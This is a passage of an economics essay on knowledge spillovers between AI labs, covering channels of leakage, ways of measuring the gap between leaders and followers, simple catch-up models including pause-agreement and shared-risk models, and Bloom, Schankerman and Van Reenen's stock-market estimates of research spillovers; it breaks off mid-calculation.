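# Knowledge spillovers between AI labs and how far they help followers catch up

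## What a spillover is and what the gap between AI labs means

A knowledge spillover is a benefit that one firm gets from another firm's research without paying its full cost. Economists have measured spillovers in many industries, and the question now is how large they are between AI labs, the companies that develop large AI models. These labs differ in how much compute they have, meaning the computing power used to run experiments, train models and serve users. According to *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), an essay by the research group Epoch AI, which collects data on AI, the American company Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese labs MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. Stan (2026), in *China’s AI financing gap*, quotes the founder of DeepSeek, another Chinese lab, as saying, "We simply can't afford to train the largest models."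 Yet the best Chinese models are only months behind the best American ones.

According to Epoch AI, a lab with little compute could stay this close by inventing better methods faster than its richer rivals, replicating their inventions, or training on their models' outputs. The last two rely on spillovers. It is hard to tell from outside which has happened, because a lab that gets good results from few chips may have thought of the method itself or learned it from someone else.

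Spillovers narrow the gap between labs only to the extent that they help the follower more than the leader. If a trick makes every lab's compute twice as effective, a tenfold gap remains tenfold. Epoch AI doubts that spillovers favor followers by enough to offset having ten times less compute.

### Help, harm and location

Research by one firm can help or hurt other firms, and for a long time economists' estimates mixed the two effects. Bloom, Schankerman and Van Reenen (2007) set out to separate them in *Identifying Technology Spillovers and Product Market Rivalry*. A technological spillover is a benefit that passes between firms working on similar technology, wherever they are. Business stealing is the loss a firm suffers when a competitor's research takes its customers or lowers its prices. Although business stealing is a harm, economists often call it a spillover too, because it also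 affects firms that had no say in the research.

To see the difference, we need to know how close two firms are in technology and, separately, how close they are in the market. Bloom and colleagues measured closeness in technology by taking the share of each firm's patents in each of 426 technology classes and calculating how far two firms' shares overlap, on a scale from 0 (no class in common) to 1 (the same mix). They measured closeness in the market the same way, using each firm's sales across industries. Their favourite example has four firms, and the figures below come from Bloom, Schankerman and Van Reenen's *Supplement to “Identifying Technology Spillovers and Product Market Rivalry”* (2013).

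| Pair of firms | Closeness in technology | Closeness in the market |
|---|---|---|
| IBM and Apple | 0.64 | 0.65 |
| Intel and Motorola | 0.46 | 0.34 |
| IBM and Intel | 0.76 | 0.01 |
| IBM and Motorola | 0.46 | 0.01 |
| Apple and Intel | 0.47 | 0.00 |
| Apple and Motorola | 0.17 | 0.02 |
| Average pair in the whole sample | 0.038 | 0.015 |

All four firms are close in technology by the standards of the sample. Even Apple and Motorola, the most distant pair, overlap more than four times as much as the average pair. But during the study period (1980 to 2001), only two of the six pairs competed seriously for customers. IBM and Apple both sold personal computers, and Intel and Motorola both sold chips. So a discovery at Intel could help IBM's engineers and take almost no sales from IBM, while one at Apple could help the same engineers but also draw away people who would have bought an IBM machine.

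Firms can also compete in the same market while working on different technologies. Gillette, which owned Duracell, competed in batteries with Valence Technologies (market closeness 0.33), but Gillette did its research on products such as razors, and the two firms' technologies hardly overlapped (0.01). Valence's research on lithium batteries could threaten Gillette's sales, but Gillette could learn little from it.

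Economists also use these closeness scores to calculate each firm's spillover pool. They multiply every other firm's research stock by its closeness to that firm, then add up the results. A dollar of Intel's research adds 76 cents to IBM's pool, and a dollar of Apple's adds 64 cents.

The leading AI labs build similar models by similar methods and sell them to many of the same customers, which makes them much more like IBM and Apple than like IBM and Intel. One lab's breakthrough should therefore give its rivals something to copy and also threaten their revenue. For this reason, it is a mistake to define technological spillovers simply as spillovers within an industry, as Epoch AI does in a footnote. Bloom and colleagues object to that approach because a single total for an industry's research can't separate the help it gives other firms from the harm it does them.

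A geographic spillover is a benefit that passes between firms whose researchers work near each other. Researchers in Beijing can read a paper from San Francisco as easily as researchers across the street from its authors can, but they miss the informal conversations that happen in person. Epoch AI suspects that geographic spillovers favour the cluster of compute-rich labs in the Bay Area. If that is right, they widen the gap between leaders and distant followers, and evidence that knowledge spreads easily within a hub is only weak evidence that it reaches anyone outside.

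AI labs can make similar advances at the same time without a spillover. For example, a new generation of chips might make a training method practical for the first time, leading five labs to adopt it in the same season. Bloom and colleagues take this problem seriously in their own data. A new opportunity can lead every firm in a field to do more research and become more productive at once, and a careless researcher would mistake that for firms learning from each other. The same doubt applies to most stories about AI labs arriving at similar ideas within months of each other.

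### How knowledge leaves a lab

Knowledge gets out of an AI lab through at least seven channels:

- Labs publish. Google researchers described the transformer, the design behind most current language models, in a free preprint in 2017, an example that Azoulay, Krieger and Nagaraj, in *Old Moats for New Models*, use to show how little patents protect such models from imitation.
- Researchers change jobs and take what they know with them. Meta reportedly offered leading researchers $200 million to $500 million each in 2025, according to *AI Spillover is Different* (2025), and at those prices the hiring firm pays for a good part of what it learns.
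- Researchers at different labs talk. A remark about which approach failed can save the listener weeks of experiments.
- Outsiders reconstruct a method from public hints. A small academic team came close to AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release and with only an outline of the design to go on.
- Rivals learn that something is possible at all, which takes much of the risk out of trying it. Epoch AI calls this a "four minute mile" effect, after the running barrier that others soon passed once Roger Bannister had broken it.
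- Some labs release open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. A rival can study such a model or train it further without repeating the original training run.
- A lab can put a large number of questions to a rival's model and train its own model on the answers. People in the field call this distillation, although strictly the term means training on the stronger model's full output probabilities. US agencies have accused six Chinese companies of training on American models, though analysts see other explanations for the companies' progress too, as Osmonbekov (2026), in *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US*, reported.

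Papers and job moves spread different kinds of knowledge. A paper can convey a design, but Azoulay and colleagues argue that much of the skill in training a model is closer to craft: choosing an architecture, cleaning the data, and finding settings that work by trial and error. People learn these skills by working alongside those who have them. Azoulay and colleagues compare AI with genetic engineering, where the basic science was open to everyone but the techniques spread slowly for years because newcomers needed something like an apprenticeship with the pioneers. If AI is similar, job moves should matter more than the volume of published papers would suggest. Azoulay and colleagues tentatively conclude that secrecy and reliance on craft keep much of the pioneers' knowledge from spreading, but they expect staff moves to spread more of it as AI talent becomes less scarce.

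None of the seven channels carries compute. Two labs can use the same idea at the same time, but they can't both train on the same chip. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) describes the extreme case of openness, in which every lab publishes its findings about capabilities immediately and all labs work from one shared frontier. Even then, a lab with a tenth as many chips as another would run fewer experiments and train smaller models.

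Knowledge also flows toward the leaders. Big labs read the academic literature, study open-weight models and hire from smaller competitors and universities. Researchers have moved from OpenAI to the French lab Mistral, but many have also moved from poorer institutions to richer ones.

### Four different gaps

At the start of December 2026 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest score of any public model on an index that Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, used to compare models over time, and Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese lab Moonshot, led the open-weight models. More broadly, Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, counts three American companies at the frontier and dozens of Chinese contenders. (The frontier here means the best capability that any publicly available model has reached at a given date.)

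How far behind the followers are depends on what one measures, and people who disagree about "the gap" are often talking about different quantities.

One way to measure the gap between two labs is the difference in their models' capability scores. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 368 on Raschka's index and Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337, a gap of 31 points. *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (2026) measures gaps this way and finds that the leader's margin over the 10th, 20th and 50th models in the ranking has narrowed. But points are specific to one test, and a reader can't tell whether 31 points is a large gap without knowing how fast scores normally rise.

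The gap can also be measured in time, as the lag between the date the frontier reached some level and the date a follower reached it. For Kimi K3.1 Pro, the lag is two or three months, depending on whether one counts to its release or to early December. The same gap in points can mean a different lag, depending on how fast the frontier has been rising. A follower 30 points down is three months behind if the frontier has been rising by 10 points a month, but six weeks behind if it has been rising by 20. Raschka adds that labs may have reached these scores earlier with private models, in which case the lag behind the leaders' private models is longer.

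A lag measures how long ago the leader was at the follower's current level, not how long the follower will need to reach the leader's. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) calls the second quantity catch-up time and defines it as the number of months the leader could halt completely and still be ahead. Catch-up time depends on the follower's speed. With a tenth of the compute and nothing to copy, a follower might need a year to make the progress that took the leader three months. With good access to the leader's methods, it might need only a few weeks. Spillovers have much of their effect by shortening catch-up time, and two followers with the same lag could need very different amounts of time to catch up.

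The gap can also be measured in compute. Between countries, *America and China*, Dan Wang's essay in Freedom Frequency, puts the American advantage at about seven to one, and *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) puts it at nine to one. Ratios between individual labs can be quite different, and they don't closely match the labs' scores. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* puts Anthropic well behind OpenAI in compute in 2025, but about a year later Anthropic had the top public model on Raschka's index.

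Which compute one counts also matters. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent around $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024, of which only about $500 million went into the final training runs of the models it released. Most of the rest was spent on finding out what to do, through experiments, synthetic data and basic research. A competitor that already knew what worked could skip part of that search and repeat the result for a fraction of the total, though it would still have to pay for its own final run. Spillovers can therefore substitute for some kinds of compute but not others. The saving also has limits in practice, since MiniMax and Zhipu AI still spend much more on experiments than on final training runs.

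The last gap is in market value, or what investors think the firms are worth. It can change even when the models don't. According to Gul, US technology stocks lost $1 trillion when DeepSeek became widely known in early 2025, although no American model had become worse. A plausible explanation is that investors expected business stealing by cheaper competitors and priced it in before it happened.

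Economists also look for spillovers in firms' market value. Bloom and colleagues study it alongside patents, productivity and research spending, and in their model only market value can reveal business stealing. The effect of other firms' research on a firm's value can be written as an elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity that goes with a one percent change in another. Epoch AI cites an estimate that when other firms working on similar technology raise their research by 10 percent, a firm's own market value rises by 2 to 3 percent, an elasticity of 0.2 to 0.3. That is a sizeable benefit to shareholders, but converting it into points on a benchmark or months of lag would take further assumptions about how a lab's knowledge becomes a better model and how a better model becomes profit.

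## Models of a leader and a follower

To turn a flow of knowledge into months of lag, we need a model of how two labs advance. A very simple model with three numbers is enough to show the main effects. The leader's capability rises by g points a month. The follower's own research adds h points a month, and by copying the leader it also gains a fraction d of the remaining gap each month. We call d the rate of leakage. The values used here for all three numbers are made up for illustration.

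Each month the gap therefore changes by

g − h − d × gap

If g is larger than h, the leader pulls away at first, because there is little to copy when the two labs are close. As the gap widens, the follower copies more, until it moves as fast as the leader when the gap reaches (g − h)/d points. The leader covered those points at speed g, so the follower lags by (1 − h/g)/d months.

If g is 1, h is 0.6 and d is 0.1, the gap settles at 4 points, a lag of 4 months. At that distance the follower gains 0.6 points a month from its own research and 0.4 from copying, which together match the leader's speed. Changing one or two of the numbers gives the following results.

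| Change | Gap (points) | Lag (months) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 |
| Leakage halves (d = 0.05) | 8 | 8 |
| The leader doubles its speed (g = 2) | 14 | 7 |
| Both labs double the speed of their own research (g = 2, h = 1.2) | 8 | 4 |
| The follower halves its own research (h = 0.3) | 7 | 7 |
| The follower does no research (h = 0) | 10 | 10 |

Leakage alone holds the gap steady but does not close it while h is below g. Even if half the gap leaked every month, the follower would stay 0.8 months behind. To overtake, it has to do research faster than the leader. But without leakage, this follower would fall another 0.4 points behind every month indefinitely. A lab that stays four months behind for years may get 40 percent of its progress from spillovers.

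The leader's lead in months is also limited. It never exceeds 1/d, which is 10 months here, no matter how fast the leader moves, because a faster leader also leaves the follower more to copy.

If the leader now stops, the follower has 4 points to cover and starts at 1 point a month. At that pace it would need 4 months, but it has less to copy as it gets closer, and by the end it slows to little more than 0.6 points a month. It catches up after ln(1 + d × gap/h)/d months, or about 5.1.

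We can't infer how much a follower copies from its lag alone. The lag is also 4 months if the follower does most of the work itself (h = 0.8, d = 0.05) or very little of it (h = 0.2, d = 0.2). Both followers stay 4 months behind until the leader stops. Then the one that does most of its own research catches up in about 4.5 months, while the one that mostly copies needs about 8.

### Copying takes research

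In the last row of the table, a lab that does no research stays ten months behind forever. This is hard to believe, because it rests on the model's assumption that copying takes no effort. In *Absorptive Capacity*, Cohen and Levinthal (1990) used that term for a firm's ability to recognize the value of outside information, take it in and apply it commercially. They suggested that this ability depends largely on how much related knowledge the firm already has. In *Innovation and Learning* (1989), they had assumed that firms do research partly to learn from competitors, universities and government laboratories.

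We can put this into the small model by making leakage proportional to the follower's own research. If the follower halves its research, d also falls from 0.1 to 0.05, and the lag rises to 14 months, compared with 7 under free copying. A follower that does no research falls behind without limit. In *Knowledge Spillovers, Innovation and Growth*, Aghion and Jaravel apply the same idea to countries, where it helps explain why some catch up and others diverge.

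Strict proportionality is probably too strong an assumption for AI. A firm needs little research of its own to download an open-weight model and run it. It needs much more to act on a rumour that some training method works at a rival, because it has to run its own experiments to find the settings. Compute therefore helps a follower both make its own discoveries and test what it hears about other labs' discoveries.

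### What leakage does to the incentive to invent

The small model also assumes that the leader's speed stays the same even when its ideas spill over to followers. Arrow (1962), in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention*, gave the classic reason to doubt this. Information is costly to produce but cheap to pass on, so once it exists, society does best if everyone can use it for free. But free use leaves the inventor without a reward, so Arrow expected private firms to do too little research. Spence (1984), in *Cost Reduction, Competition, and Industry Performance*, agreed that spillovers weaken the incentive to do research, but noted that they also make progress cheaper for the industry as a whole.

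Suppose leakage doubles to 0.2 and the leader responds by cutting its speed from 1 to 0.8. The lag falls from 4 months to 1.25, partly because the leader has slowed. But both labs end up advancing more slowly, and after about 14 months the follower is less capable than it would have been if leakage had stayed at 0.1.

Spillovers can increase the follower's research rather than reduce it. If a firm must do research to learn from others, having more to learn makes its research more valuable. Cohen and Levinthal showed in 1989 that spillovers within an industry may raise its total research for this reason, contrary to the traditional result. Theory doesn't settle which effect is larger for AI labs.

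Leaders can also change what they work on. *Knowledge Generality, Competition and Growth* (Shi, 2025) models two firms that choose between general research, which is useful across many technologies, and firm-specific research, which mostly helps the firm that does it. A follower catches up faster when the leader does more general research, but only to the extent that the follower does general research too, so the model includes absorptive capacity. The leader therefore favors firm-specific research, which rivals can't use against it, and the follower favors general research.

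To test this, Shi scored American patents from 1980 to 2018 for generality, meaning how widely later citations to a patent were spread across fields. An Oracle patent on software that uses a device's location scored 0.83 because inventors in many fields built on it, while an IBM patent on a "stack clearing device" scored 0.18. Market leaders' patents were indeed less general than followers'. Shi then compared US states by how strictly they enforce non-compete agreements, which stop employees from joining rivals. Where enforcement was stricter, and researchers could carry less knowledge to competitors, leaders' patents were more general and followers' were less general. This fits the idea that leaders choose their research partly based on what knowledge will leak to rivals.

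In Shi's model, fitted to the US economy of the late 1990s, very efficient leakage within an industry could lower overall growth because leaders cut back so far on general research. The size of this effect may not carry over to AI labs, since they keep much of what they know secret and patents are a poor guide to them, but the direction seems plausible. A lab with ten times its rivals' compute could favour methods that pay off only at a scale its rivals can't reach, and d would then fall even if employees shared as much as before.

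### Leakage in both directions

So far knowledge has flowed only from the leader to the follower, but the leader learns from others too. Let s be the speed that spillovers add to the follower and k the speed they add to the leader. The gap then changes each month by

(g − h) − (s − k)

Spillovers leave the follower closer than it would otherwise be only if they help it more than they help the leader, so that s is larger than k. The gap shrinks only if s − k is larger than g − h, the leader's advantage in its own research. In the worked example, s is d times the gap and k is zero. If the leader also gained 0.1 points a month from everyone else's work, the gap would settle at 5 points and the lag at about 4.5 months.

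A published trick that doubles the yield of every lab's experiments doubles both g and h. The gap in points then doubles, but the lag stays at 4 months, as the table shows.

### How long a halted leader stays ahead

Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, uses nearly the same equation in *Agreements Have a Clock*, which asks how long two rival countries could keep an agreement to pause AI development. The follower's speed is

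own research + δ × gap

where δ (delta) plays the part of d. Own research is no longer constant, since it grows with the follower's compute and with the capability of its models, which help to do the research. If one holds it constant anyway, the gap settles at exactly the level in the small model.

In a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, the follower is six months behind the leader and would need twelve months to catch up if the leader halted. Gan takes both figures as targets. To match them, the follower has to close 10.6 percent of the gap each month through diffusion, Gan's word for leakage, and diffusion has to supply 81 percent of the follower's progress at the start.

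The 81 percent figure follows from the assumption that catching up takes twice as long as the lag, not from a measurement. A follower that did everything itself, at a constant speed, would need six months to cover a six-month lag. The longer it takes beyond that, the more it must have relied on the leader. If research speeds are constant and catching up still takes twelve months, diffusion's share would be 94 percent for a four-month lag and 58 percent for an eight-month lag. Gan describes the numbers as a scenario rather than estimates, and they concern future systems that automate much of AI research.

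The model is still useful for showing what slows a follower down. Halving diffusion lengthens the catch-up time from 12 months to only 14.9, because the follower closes the last part of the gap mostly through its own research. Cutting the follower's research speed by a quarter lengthens it to 13.5 months. Compute can have a much larger effect. A follower that is six months behind but has as much research capacity as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months, even with nothing to copy. If both sides pause for two years while their stocks of chips keep growing, the original follower's catch-up time falls from 12 months to 5.7, although neither side's models improve during the pause.

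The model's weak point is its treatment of absorptive capacity. Gan calculates that the follower's research produces only as much as 1.7 percent of the leader's compute would. Yet in the model the follower absorbs more than a tenth of the gap every month, and would do so even if it did no research. If copying takes experiments, a lab with so few resources would probably copy more slowly. The model also leaves out anything the leader learns from the follower.

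### When every lab publishes everything

Gan's other November paper, *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models three equal labs in one country. They compete for a commercial prize, and their research adds to the risk of a catastrophe that would wipe them all out. When they share every finding immediately, the gap between them is zero by assumption, leaving only their speed to be explained.

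A lab in this model slows down until the danger it avoids by waiting one more month is worth no more than what it gains by arriving a month sooner. Let V be the fall in total danger from one more month of delay. Competing labs with private findings stop slowing down where

V = Nr + κ(N − 1)π

Here N is the number of labs, r is the monthly discount rate (how much less a reward is worth if it comes a month later), κ (kappa) is how strongly a head start improves a lab's odds of winning, and π is the prize's share of everything the labs stand to gain. With three labs, a discount rate of 0.25 percent, κ at 0.075 and π at one half, the right side comes to 8.3 percent a month. The contest for the prize accounts for 7.5 of that. Under full sharing the condition shrinks to

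V = r

or 0.25 percent. No lab can get ahead, so the contest disappears. Each lab's research also moves the shared frontier for everyone, and Gan shows that a lab then gives the common danger its full weight, where before it counted only a third of the danger it added.

How much compute the labs put into capability research depends very strongly on whether they compete or share everything. Competing labs put in 50 percent and take 18 months to get from automated coding to AI that surpasses human scientists, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. Labs that share everything put in 0.06 percent, as they would under the best common rule, and take 69 months, with a 6 percent chance of catastrophe.

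This resembles an extreme form of Arrow's argument but has a different cause. Arrow's inventors hold back because research costs money. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, research has no price, and a lab's goal doesn't include the revenue it loses by taking compute away from customers. Only the danger makes labs slow down. If there were no risk of catastrophe, V would be zero and even fully sharing labs would put as much compute into research as the model allows. A reader who thinks the risk is small should therefore expect much less slowing. Gan didn't measure the strength of the contest either, and instead chose κ so that competing labs would spend the assumed 50 percent.

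Gan names three ways in which real openness falls short of this. Labs publish late, which gives them a head start and restores part of the contest. They keep some research private. Foreign rivals can also read whatever they publish, which the model leaves out. The more relevant lesson for a follower today is probably that a rule requiring leaders to share could change how much research they do as well as how much they share.

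### When income pays for more hardware

Both of Gan's models are about capability. Sytsma (2026), in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a report from the research organization RAND, asks whether a lead in AI could become a lasting lead in income. The model has two economic blocs, and in it AI can replace human labor completely. Once the leader's initial head start has faded, three gaps drive one another:

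- The technology gap changes by λx × the technology gap + β × the deployment gap. Deployment means how widely a bloc uses AI in its economy.
- The deployment gap changes by ρ × the technology gap + λz × the deployment gap, with an extra brake if the leader runs short of hardware.
- The hardware gap changes by μ × the income gap + λh × the hardware gap.

When λx is negative, technology tends to converge because the follower learns and imitates, so −λx corresponds to d in the small model. When λx is positive, better AI speeds up AI research so much that the technology gap causes itself to widen further. The other links are economic. β stands for learning from use, ρ for the wider use that better AI attracts, and μ for the leader's tendency to spend its extra income on data centers and chips.

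If hardware is plentiful, a lead grows without limit when βρ > λxλz, even if λx and λz are both negative. In that case, use improves the technology and better technology attracts more use, faster than imitation can offset these gains. If hardware is scarce and investment responds quickly to profits, the condition is βμ > λx(λh + μ), and the leader stays ahead by spending its income on hardware. The companion essay, also titled *Decisive Economic Advantage*, uses DeepSeek to illustrate that a lab can close a capability gap through efficiency without closing the gap in deployment or infrastructure.

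Technology still can't converge completely in these cases. But if β is zero and λx is negative, the technology gap shrinks to zero, and within the ranges that Sytsma uses, the hardware gap then does too. In the model, a lead can last even though rivals copy, as long as the leader keeps gaining knowledge from using AI at scale that the rivals don't get.

Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations with parameter values drawn at random from wide ranges. Depending on the length of the head start and the speed of investment, 20 to 24 percent of the runs converged, and in 39 to 62 percent the leader's income reached at least 100 times the follower's within 20 years. These shares depend heavily on the range chosen for λx. Sytsma drew it evenly from −0.30 to 0.50 a year, so technology growth was self-reinforcing in about five runs in eight, and every such run diverges. The upper end of the range comes from a rough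 calculation of how much automated AI research might speed up software progress, and the historical record does not establish the value of either β or ρ.

Of the 2,024 runs that reached a hundredfold gap, only 82 did so without self-feeding technology, 80 of them through hardware and two through deployment and learning alone. Those 82 are about one in eighteen of the roughly 1,500 runs whose technology tended to converge. More than half of those 1,500 runs converged. In the simulations, economic feedback can therefore preserve a lead against imitation, but under Sytsma's assumptions it seldom produces an extreme one.

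The speed of leakage also matters a lot. At the fastest convergence Sytsma allows, 30 percent a year, halving a technology gap would take more than two years, while the rate in Gan's *Agreements Have a Clock* would halve a capability gap in under seven months. In the hardware condition with μ at 0.1 and λh at −0.2, a β above 0.15 is enough to make the lead grow if technology converges at 15 percent a year. At Gan's rate, β would have to exceed 1.28, but the highest value in Sytsma's range is 1.

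The two rates measure different things. Sytsma's technology gap covers the general sophistication of a whole economy, which may well spread slowly. For AI models, slow leakage is hard to reconcile with short lags. In the small model, if a follower closed only 2.5 percent of the gap each month through leakage (about 30 percent a year) and still stayed three months behind, its own research would have to run at more than 92 percent of the leader's pace, which would be remarkable for a lab with a tenth of the compute.

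## Stock-market estimates of research spillovers between firms

The leakage rates in these models are assumptions, because nobody can directly observe how much knowledge passes between AI labs. Economists have the same problem in every industry, and one way around it is to look at the market value of firms that might be receiving the knowledge. If outside research is useful to a firm, its market value should rise when other firms working on similar technology do more research. Bloom, Schankerman and Van Reenen used this idea to develop what has become the standard method, and published their final estimates in 2013.

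### Closeness in technology and in the market

Bloom and colleagues calculated their closeness scores with a formula that the economist Adam Jaffe introduced in 1986. Suppose one firm, Alder, has 30 patents in speech recognition and 40 in chip design, and another, Birch, has 400 in chip design and 300 in displays.

1. In each class, multiply the two firms' patent counts, then add up the results. Only chip design contributes, since it is the only class where both firms have patents: 40 × 400 = 16,000.
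2. For each firm, square the count in every class, add the squares and take the square root. This gives √(30² + 40²) = 50 for Alder and √(400² + 300²) = 500 for Birch.
3. Divide the 16,000 by the product of the two square roots: 16,000 / (50 × 500) = 0.64.

Jaffe's formula uses each firm's patent shares instead of its patent counts, but both give the same answer because a firm's total cancels out. Birch is ten times larger than Alder, but this doesn't affect how close the two firms are by this measure.

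The same calculation with sales in place of patents gives closeness in the market. Suppose Alder sells $10 million of dictation software and nothing else, while Birch sells $70 million of dictation software and $240 million of phones. Their market closeness is then (10 × 70) / (10 × 250) = 0.28.

Economists still use Jaffe's measure, for example in *Allocative Efficiency and the Returns to Innovation* (2026). The measure's main weakness is that it treats any two different classes as unrelated. Alder's speech patents and Birch's display patents add nothing to the two firms' closeness, even if firms that work on one technology often work on the other. Bloom and colleagues therefore also tried a broader measure, which Lucking, Bloom and Van Reenen (2018) set out in full in *Have R&D Spillovers Changed?*. It gives each pair of classes a score between 0 and 1, based on how often the same firms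 patent in both. If speech recognition and displays score 0.5, and chip design is unrelated to either, the closeness of Alder and Birch rises from 0.64 to 0.82.

### Two pools and a regression

A firm's research stock is the sum of its past research spending, with older spending counting for less. If Birch has a research stock of $1 billion, it adds $640 million to Alder's spillover pool (the technology pool) and $280 million to a matching pool for product-market rivals.

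The regression then relates market value to both pools:

ln(Q) = own research + b × ln(technology pool) + c × ln(rival pool) + firm effect + year effect + controls + error

Q is Tobin's Q, the firm's market value divided by the value of its physical and other non-research assets. The equation uses the previous year's pools. Because Q and the pools are in logarithms, b and c are elasticities. Bloom and colleagues' theory predicts a positive b because of technological spillovers and a negative c because of business stealing.

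The firm effect, a constant for each firm, accounts for whatever makes Alder permanently more valuable than Birch, such as a strong brand, so the regression compares Alder with itself in other years. The year effect accounts for anything that moves all firms together, such as a stock-market boom. With both effects included, the regression tests whether Alder gains value relative to the market when the firms close to it build up their research faster than other firms do.

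This can separate help from harm only if the two pools move somewhat independently. They do in the sample used in *Have R&D Spillovers Declined in the 21st Century?* (Lucking, Bloom and Van Reenen, 2019), an update of the 2013 study, where their correlation is 0.43. The regression also needs to include both pools. Leaving out the rival pool lowered the estimated benefit of the technology pool from 0.324 to 0.284, presumably because the estimate then included some of the harm from rivals.

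### Common shocks and tax credits

Firm and year effects can't control for a new opportunity that benefits a whole field at once. If a new kind of laser makes optical networks practical, for example, every optics firm may do more research and rise in value without learning anything from the others.

To avoid this problem, Bloom and colleagues used research tax credits as an instrumental variable, an outside source of variation that helps separate cause from correlation. US states have offered different credits at different times, and federal credits affect firms differently. A credit makes research cheaper for reasons that should have little to do with lasers.

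The calculation goes as follows. Suppose a state offers a 5 percent credit, there is no federal credit, and state and federal corporate taxes add up to 30 percent. The tax part of the cost of research there is

(1 − 0.05 − 0.30) / (1 − 0.30) = 0.93

compared with 1 if there were no credit, so research is about 7 percent cheaper. The addresses of inventors on a firm's patents show where it does its research. If a third of Birch's inventors work in that state, Birch's research becomes a little over 2 percent cheaper on average. Economists then weight these cost changes by closeness, just as they weight research stocks, and estimate b and c only from the movements in the pools that tax changes predict. If Alder gains value after a credit in another state leads Birch to do more research, a boom in Alder's own field is a less likely explanation.

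The method assumes that the credits affect Alder only through research. If a state introduced a credit because its optics firms were booming, the original problem would return. The instruments must also predict the pools strongly enough, and in Lucking and colleagues' study they do. The test statistics are 3,439 for the technology pool and 864 for the rival pool, and economists typically start to worry below about 10.

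### What the two studies found

The 2013 study covered 705 US firms from 1981 to 2001. A 10 percent larger technology pool was associated with a 3.8 percent higher market value, and a 10 percent larger rival pool was associated with a 0.8 percent lower market value. The 3.8 percent estimate has a wide margin of error, from about 1.6 to 6.0 percent.

Lucking and colleagues extended the data to 2015 and nearly tripled the number of firms, to 1,985. Better matching of patents to firms brought in many smaller companies, and the median number of employees fell from about 3,800 to 1,300. The table gives the elasticities from both studies. A dagger marks those not distinguishable from zero at the 5 percent level.

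| Relationship | 2013 study | 2019 study | 2019 study with tax credits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technology pool and market value | 0.381 | 0.324 | 0.102† |
| Rival pool and market value | −0.083 | −0.086 | −0.085 |
| Own research and market value | 0.496 | 0.324 | 0.339 |
| Technology pool and productivity | 0.191 | 0.236 | 0.287 |
| Rival pool and productivity | −0.005† | −0.010† | −0.010† |
| Own research and productivity | 0.043 | 0.015 | 0.013 |
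| Technology pool and patents | 0.417 | 0.284 | 0.269 |
| Technology pool and research intensity | 0.100† | 0.125 | 0.198 |
| Rival pool and research intensity | 0.083 | 0.054 | 0.050† |

The two studies agree closely on market value when the estimates don't use tax credits. When they do, the estimated harm from rivals stays the same, but the estimated benefit from the technology pool falls by two-thirds, and the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from zero to 0.21. Lucking and colleagues suggest that common shocks had inflated the estimate made without tax credits.

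The 2013 study doesn't fit that explanation, because using tax credits there raised the estimated benefit of the technology pool. The later study deserves more weight because it has three times as many observations and covers a longer period. Still, the same correction raised the estimate in one sample and lowered it in the other, so it is hard to be confident about the size of the bias or even its direction.

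The productivity results hold up much better. The regression relates a firm's sales to its workers, equipment, research and the two pools, so it doesn't depend on investors' judgment. The estimated benefit of the technology pool rises slightly, from 0.236 to 0.287, when the estimate uses tax credits, and the rival pool has no detectable effect, as the theory predicts. These figures may be too low. A firm that produces more usually has to cut its prices to sell the extra output, so its sales rise by less than its output. *Allocative Efficiency and the Returns to Innovation* corrects for this. With a demand elasticity of 5, for example, 10 percent more output means only 8 percent more sales, and an estimate of 0.236 would become 0.295.

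There is fairly good evidence that outside research makes firms more productive, and weaker evidence that it makes them more valuable. One possible reason for the difference is that investors bid up a firm's shares as soon as they expect it to benefit from others' research, which could be well before that research appears in the pool of outside research.

Investors' moods matter too. Lucking and colleagues also estimated the effects separately for each period:

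| Period | Technology pool and market value | Rival pool and market value |
|---|---|---|
| 1985–1989 | 0.237 | −0.081 |
| 1990–1994 | 0.252 | −0.076 |
| 1995–1999 | 0.352 | −0.062 |
| 2000–2004 | 0.349 | −0.039 |
| 2005–2009 | 0.251 | −0.075 |
| 2010–2015 | 0.223 | −0.095 |

In the stock-market estimates for 1995 to 2004, the benefit from the technology pool was on average 48 percent larger than in the late 1980s, and the harm from rivals was 38 percent smaller. Lucking and colleagues attribute this to enthusiasm for research-intensive firms around the dot-com boom. The productivity estimates support their explanation, since these rose by only about a tenth in the late 1990s and then fell back. Investors were paying more for firms in research-heavy fields, even though firms were learning little more from each other than before. The current boom could distort stock-market estimates for AI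 companies in the same way.

Theory leaves open whether spillovers lead firms to do more research or less, and the research-intensity results bear on this question. In the 2019 study, a 10 percent larger technology pool goes with about 1.25 percent more research relative to sales. (The text of the study gives 12.5 percent, but an elasticity of 0.125 implies a tenth of that.) The result fits Cohen and Levinthal's argument that having more to learn makes a firm's own research more valuable. It doesn't test Arrow's prediction, because that prediction is about the firms whose knowledge leaks out and the regression is about the firms that might receive it.

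Firms also do more research when their product-market rivals do. The elasticity of this response rose from 0.025 in the late 1980s to 0.084 in 2010–2015, while the elasticity of their response to research by firms working on similar technologies fell from 0.138 to 0.041. By the later period, firms seem to have reacted more to competitors than to opportunities to learn.

### Private and social returns

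Bloom and colleagues also used their estimates to work out who gains from research. The private return is the extra output a firm gets from an extra dollar of its own research stock. The social return is the extra output all firms together get from that dollar. In 2013, Bloom and colleagues estimated the social return at 55 percent and the private return at 21 percent. Lucking and colleagues estimated them at 57.7 and 13.6 percent, a ratio of about four to one.

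The later calculation is simple enough to follow in full. The median firm's sales are 2.345 times its research stock. The social return is

2.345 × (0.015 + 0.231) = 57.7 percent

where 0.015 is the effect of a firm's research on its own output and 0.231 is the effect on firms with similar technology, from a version of the regression that leaves out the rival pool. The private return is

2.345 × (0.015 + 0.5 × 0.086) = 13.6 percent

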